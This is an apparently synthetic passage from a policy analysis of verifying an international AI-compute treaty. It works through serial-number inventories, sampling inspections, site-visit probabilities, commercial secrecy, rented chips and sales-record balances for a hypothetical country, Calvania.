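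The site list has the opposite problem, because it is so short that one missed change matters. If each of the eight expansions has a 10 per cent chance of going unreported, the chance that all eight are reported is only 43 per cent. An expansion of 5,000 chips also needs more electricity, and perhaps a new building, so a satellite image or a grid company's records might reveal it. Nothing outside the building would reveal that Marlow had replaced a chip.

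### Looking for 10,000 missing chips

Suppose Calvania also moves 10,000 chips to a secret site and keeps them on its list. They are 1 per cent of the original million, but 10,000 H100 chips could do 10^24 operations in about 1.2 days. That is the most computation that MIRI's draft would allow for training one model.

Inspectors can look for missing chips by picking lines at random from the list and asking to see the chip on each. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, the chance that 300 chips picked this way are all present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

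Smaller diversions require much larger samples. The times in this table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their maximum speed:

| Chips missing from a million | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 300 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 117 days | About 29,500 |

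All this assumes that the list is up to date. If Calvania last supplied serial numbers a year ago and has since filed only no-change statements, inspectors who draw 300 lines from the old list will fail to find about 30 of the chips. Operators will have replaced about 27 of these and Calvania will have diverted about three, but the inspectors cannot tell which ones were diverted.

Inspectors could try to judge from the total number of absences. If Calvania were honest, they would find about 27, give or take five, and 30 is well within that range. To tell an absence rate of 10 per cent from one of 9 per cent by counting alone, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, they would need to check about 9,300 chips and know that the honest rate was exactly 9 per cent.

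The alternative is to ask the operator to account for all 30. This is feasible if operators keep good records, and MIRI's draft would help, since under it a replaced chip should be either in a storeroom or covered by a destruction certificate. Still, inspectors would spend most of their time on chips that broke in the ordinary way.

A younger list reduces this work in proportion to its age:

| Age of the serial list | Innocent absences in a sample of 300 | Suspect absences |
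|---|---|---|
| One year | 27 | 3 |
| 90 days | 7 | 3 |
| 30 days | 2 | 3 |
| 5 days | Fewer than 1 | 3 |

The table assumes that each return includes every replacement since the last one. If operators miss a tenth of replacements, Calvania's running list will contain 9,000 stale entries after a year, nearly as many as the chips it diverted. These add almost three innocent absences to the sample, however recent the latest update is. If operators miss only one replacement in a hundred, stale entries add about 0.3. A treaty body that wants to use small samples therefore has a strong reason to find out how many replacements operators miss.

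Inspectors can also work in the other direction, picking 300 chips in the data centres and looking for them on the list. This would reveal extra chips at a declared site, which looking for listed chips in the building cannot. This check also needs a recent list, because about 38 of the 300 chips would be missing from a year-old one, having arrived as replacements or in one of the expansions.

### Which sites to visit

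A random sample from the whole list would send inspectors to nearly every site. They might prefer to visit ten data centres and check 30 chips at each, but the result would then depend on where Calvania had taken the missing chips from:

| Source of the 10,000 missing chips | 10 sites, 30 chips at each | 40 sites, 7 or 8 chips at each |
|---|---|---|
| An equal number from every site | 95% chance of finding one | 95% |
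| All from one site | 25% | About 98% |

If Calvania took every missing chip from one data centre, that site would have lost 40 per cent of its stock, and almost any visit would reveal the loss. But inspectors who visit ten sites have only a one-in-four chance of visiting that one. A state that knew which sites they rarely visit could take the chips from those.

Visiting 40 sites a year is a heavy programme for one country, more than twice what New START allowed. On-chip location checks might eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues do not expect current chips' security features to withstand a determined state. Until chips are more secure, inspectors could visit fewer sites, chosen at random and at short notice, and accept a lower chance of detection each year. With ten random sites a year, the chance of missing a site that had lost 40 per cent of its chips would fall from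 75 per cent after one year to about 32 per cent after four, but four years is ample time to train a prohibited model.

### Why a second full list helps

When Calvania next files a full serial list, it can either enter 10,000 false lines for the missing chips, which a sample of 300 will probably expose, or leave the chips out. If it leaves them out, software comparing the new list with the old one will show that 100,000 chips are gone, of which 90,000 were replaced and 10,000 were diverted.

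Inspectors can then sample the departures. One in ten is a diverted chip instead of one in a hundred, so they need to ask about only 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. For each chip they ask about, Calvania would have to show the broken chip in a storeroom or produce a certificate of its destruction.

The same test works on an incremental update if Calvania reports the diverted chips as replaced. The formats differ when Calvania does not mention them. As with Arvenia's Dunmore laboratory, an incremental update would let Calvania explain the omission later as an oversight, whereas a full list based on a fresh scan would require it to state which building each chip is in now.

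As with the missile bases, a full re-declaration works only if Calvania compiles the list afresh. A treaty could require operators to generate the list from the machines and record when software last read each chip. A chip that software has not read for 60 days may have failed, and inspectors could sensibly include it in their sample. A dishonest state could make its software report chips that are elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to see some of the listed chips.

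### A combined design

These results point to a system much like New START's, with frequent reports of changes, a periodic full list and inspections by sample:

| Part of the system | When Calvania files it | Size in Calvania | Rule for anything it does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the site list | Within 14 days of the change | 8 lines a year | The site stays as last declared |
| Chips that arrived, left or failed | Monthly | About 10,800 lines a month | The chip is still at its site |
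| Full serial list, from a fresh scan | Yearly | 1,040,000 lines | The chip has gone, and Calvania must explain why |
| Sample counts | At random times | 300 chips from the list and 29 departures a year | Does not apply |

Monthly reports keep the number of innocent absences in a sample to about two, plus any from replacements the operators left out. The full yearly list corrects those omissions. If the first samples showed that operators were leaving out a tenth of replacements, the treaty body could ask for the full list every six months, which would halve the number of stale entries that build up between lists.

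At the end of the year, Calvania could still use the no-change statement for the 32 sites that did not expand, if the statement covered only location, owner and capacity. It could not use the statement for serial numbers, except perhaps for a site that had been switched off.

Inspectors should not always visit just after the full list is submitted, when the records are most accurate, because Calvania could bring diverted chips back in time. At a random visit, they could ask the operator for that day's list of the site before choosing which chips to see, as New START inspectors did with warhead numbers. They would also have to compare the day's list with the last full list and the monthly reports. Otherwise the operator could leave the missing chips off the day's list, and the inspectors would find every chip they chose.

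Replacements would need a practical rule about notice. MIRI's draft would require 14 days' notice for transfers, but Calvania's operators replace about 250 chips a day and can't know that far ahead which chips will fail. Each site could hold a declared stock of spares, so that only deliveries of new spares would require notice. If each site took one delivery a month, the country would submit 480 notices a year.

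The yearly list should also include a one-line statement that Calvania has no other cluster above the threshold. A statement of this kind could have covered Arvenia's Fenwick laboratory.

### Commercial secrets and the safety of the list

Companies would have reason to object to serial lists. Successive lists would show how many chips of each type a company buys, how quickly they fail and how fast the company is expanding, all of which would interest competitors and suppliers.

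Harack and colleagues treat this kind of tension between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. The tension is milder for inventories than for reports on how chips are used. Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of use would contain a company's most valuable property, such as its models and algorithms, whereas a list of chips is less directly useful to a rival.

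An operator can protect its serial list by sending the treaty body a short code for each line instead of the list itself. It computes each code from the line and a secret random number, using a mathematical function that is practically impossible to reverse. When inspectors choose 300 lines, the operator reveals those lines and their random numbers, and the inspectors recompute the codes to check that nobody has altered the lines since filing. They would see 0.03 per cent of Calvania's serial numbers.

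However, a sealed list would weaken other checks, because inspectors could no longer compare a state's serial numbers with chip makers' sales records or notice that two states had declared the same chip. It might be better to give the serial numbers to the treaty body's technical staff and only the site totals to other governments.

An enemy could also use the site list as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues accept this risk but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the danger.

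For Calvania the list would probably reveal little, because each site holds 25,000 chips and satellites can generally pick out data centres with more than 10,000. A register that covered sites with as few as 16 chips would disclose many places that foreign intelligence agencies might not know about, including universities and small firms. One intrusion into the treaty body's computers could also expose every member's sites at once. These risks are a reason to set a higher threshold for the site list than MIRI proposes, at least at first, although that would leave more room to hide chips in small clusters.

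### Rented chips

A company can own chips in one country, have another firm operate them in a second and rent them to a customer in a third. If each state declares the chips its own companies control, 25,000 chips may be reported as 75,000, and if each assumes that another state has declared them, they will not be reported at all.

MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, so the host country would normally declare them. The American rule would instead have applied to companies, including their foreign branches. A treaty based on location would still have to deal with national rules based on ownership, and serial numbers are the easiest way to tell whether two returns describe the same chips.

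Customers change much more often than sites do, so if the inventory named current users, a cloud company's entry might be out of date within hours. It is simpler to record the owner and operator in the inventory and report users separately, as Baker and colleagues do when they distinguish declarations of ownership from declarations of use.

The site list and the serial list would not reveal large users who rent their chips. A developer could rent 500 chips at each of Calvania's 20 largest sites, and so control 10,000, without changing either list. Baker and colleagues count chips under a single organisation's control as one cluster even when they are in many places, so the developer would have to declare its use. Checking that declaration would require rental records or measurements from inside the data centres.

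### Data centres that nobody declares

An undeclared data centre is as hard to deal with as Arvenia's Fenwick laboratory was. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on how rivals might check what each other's chips are doing, describes unknown data centres as a very important problem but outside its scope. Its author expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

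Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but that finding one with 1,000 is uncertain and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a group of small undeclared sites matters about as much as a single site of their combined size.

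Chips do have one advantage over laboratories, which is that few companies make the advanced ones. Their sales records can test whether a state's list is complete in the way that a material balance tests a nuclear plant's. For Calvania the calculation might look like this:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Last year's full list | 1,000,000 |
| Deliveries, from makers' sales records | +140,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | −90,000 |
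| Expected on this year's list | 1,050,000 |
| Declared on this year's list | 1,040,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 10,000 |

In this scenario, Calvania has sent 10,000 new chips from the factory to a secret site and never declared them. Every chip on its list is present, so the sample counts find nothing wrong. The balance shows the gap, and the makers' serial numbers identify the missing chips and the buyers who should be able to explain where they went. An incremental update would support the same calculation if its running total were accurate, but operators' accumulated errors would be mixed in with the 10,000.

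The balance is only as accurate as the sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and resellers may have split up deliveries made before the treaty. A state that makes its own chips also controls its factories' records. MIRI's draft would therefore put inspectors in the factories and track each new chip until it reaches a declared cluster, but older chips missing from the records would remain unaccounted for until they wore out or someone found them.

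A state could also stay under the threshold by dividing chips into small groups. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would hold just over 1,000 in total, and no cluster would need an entry. MIRI's draft forbids states to split clusters for this purpose, but the ban helps only if someone detects the splitting. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin of safety for a related problem, in which a state combines several violations that are each too small to count. With such a margin, a treaty meant to catch 1,000 chips could require declarations starting at 500.
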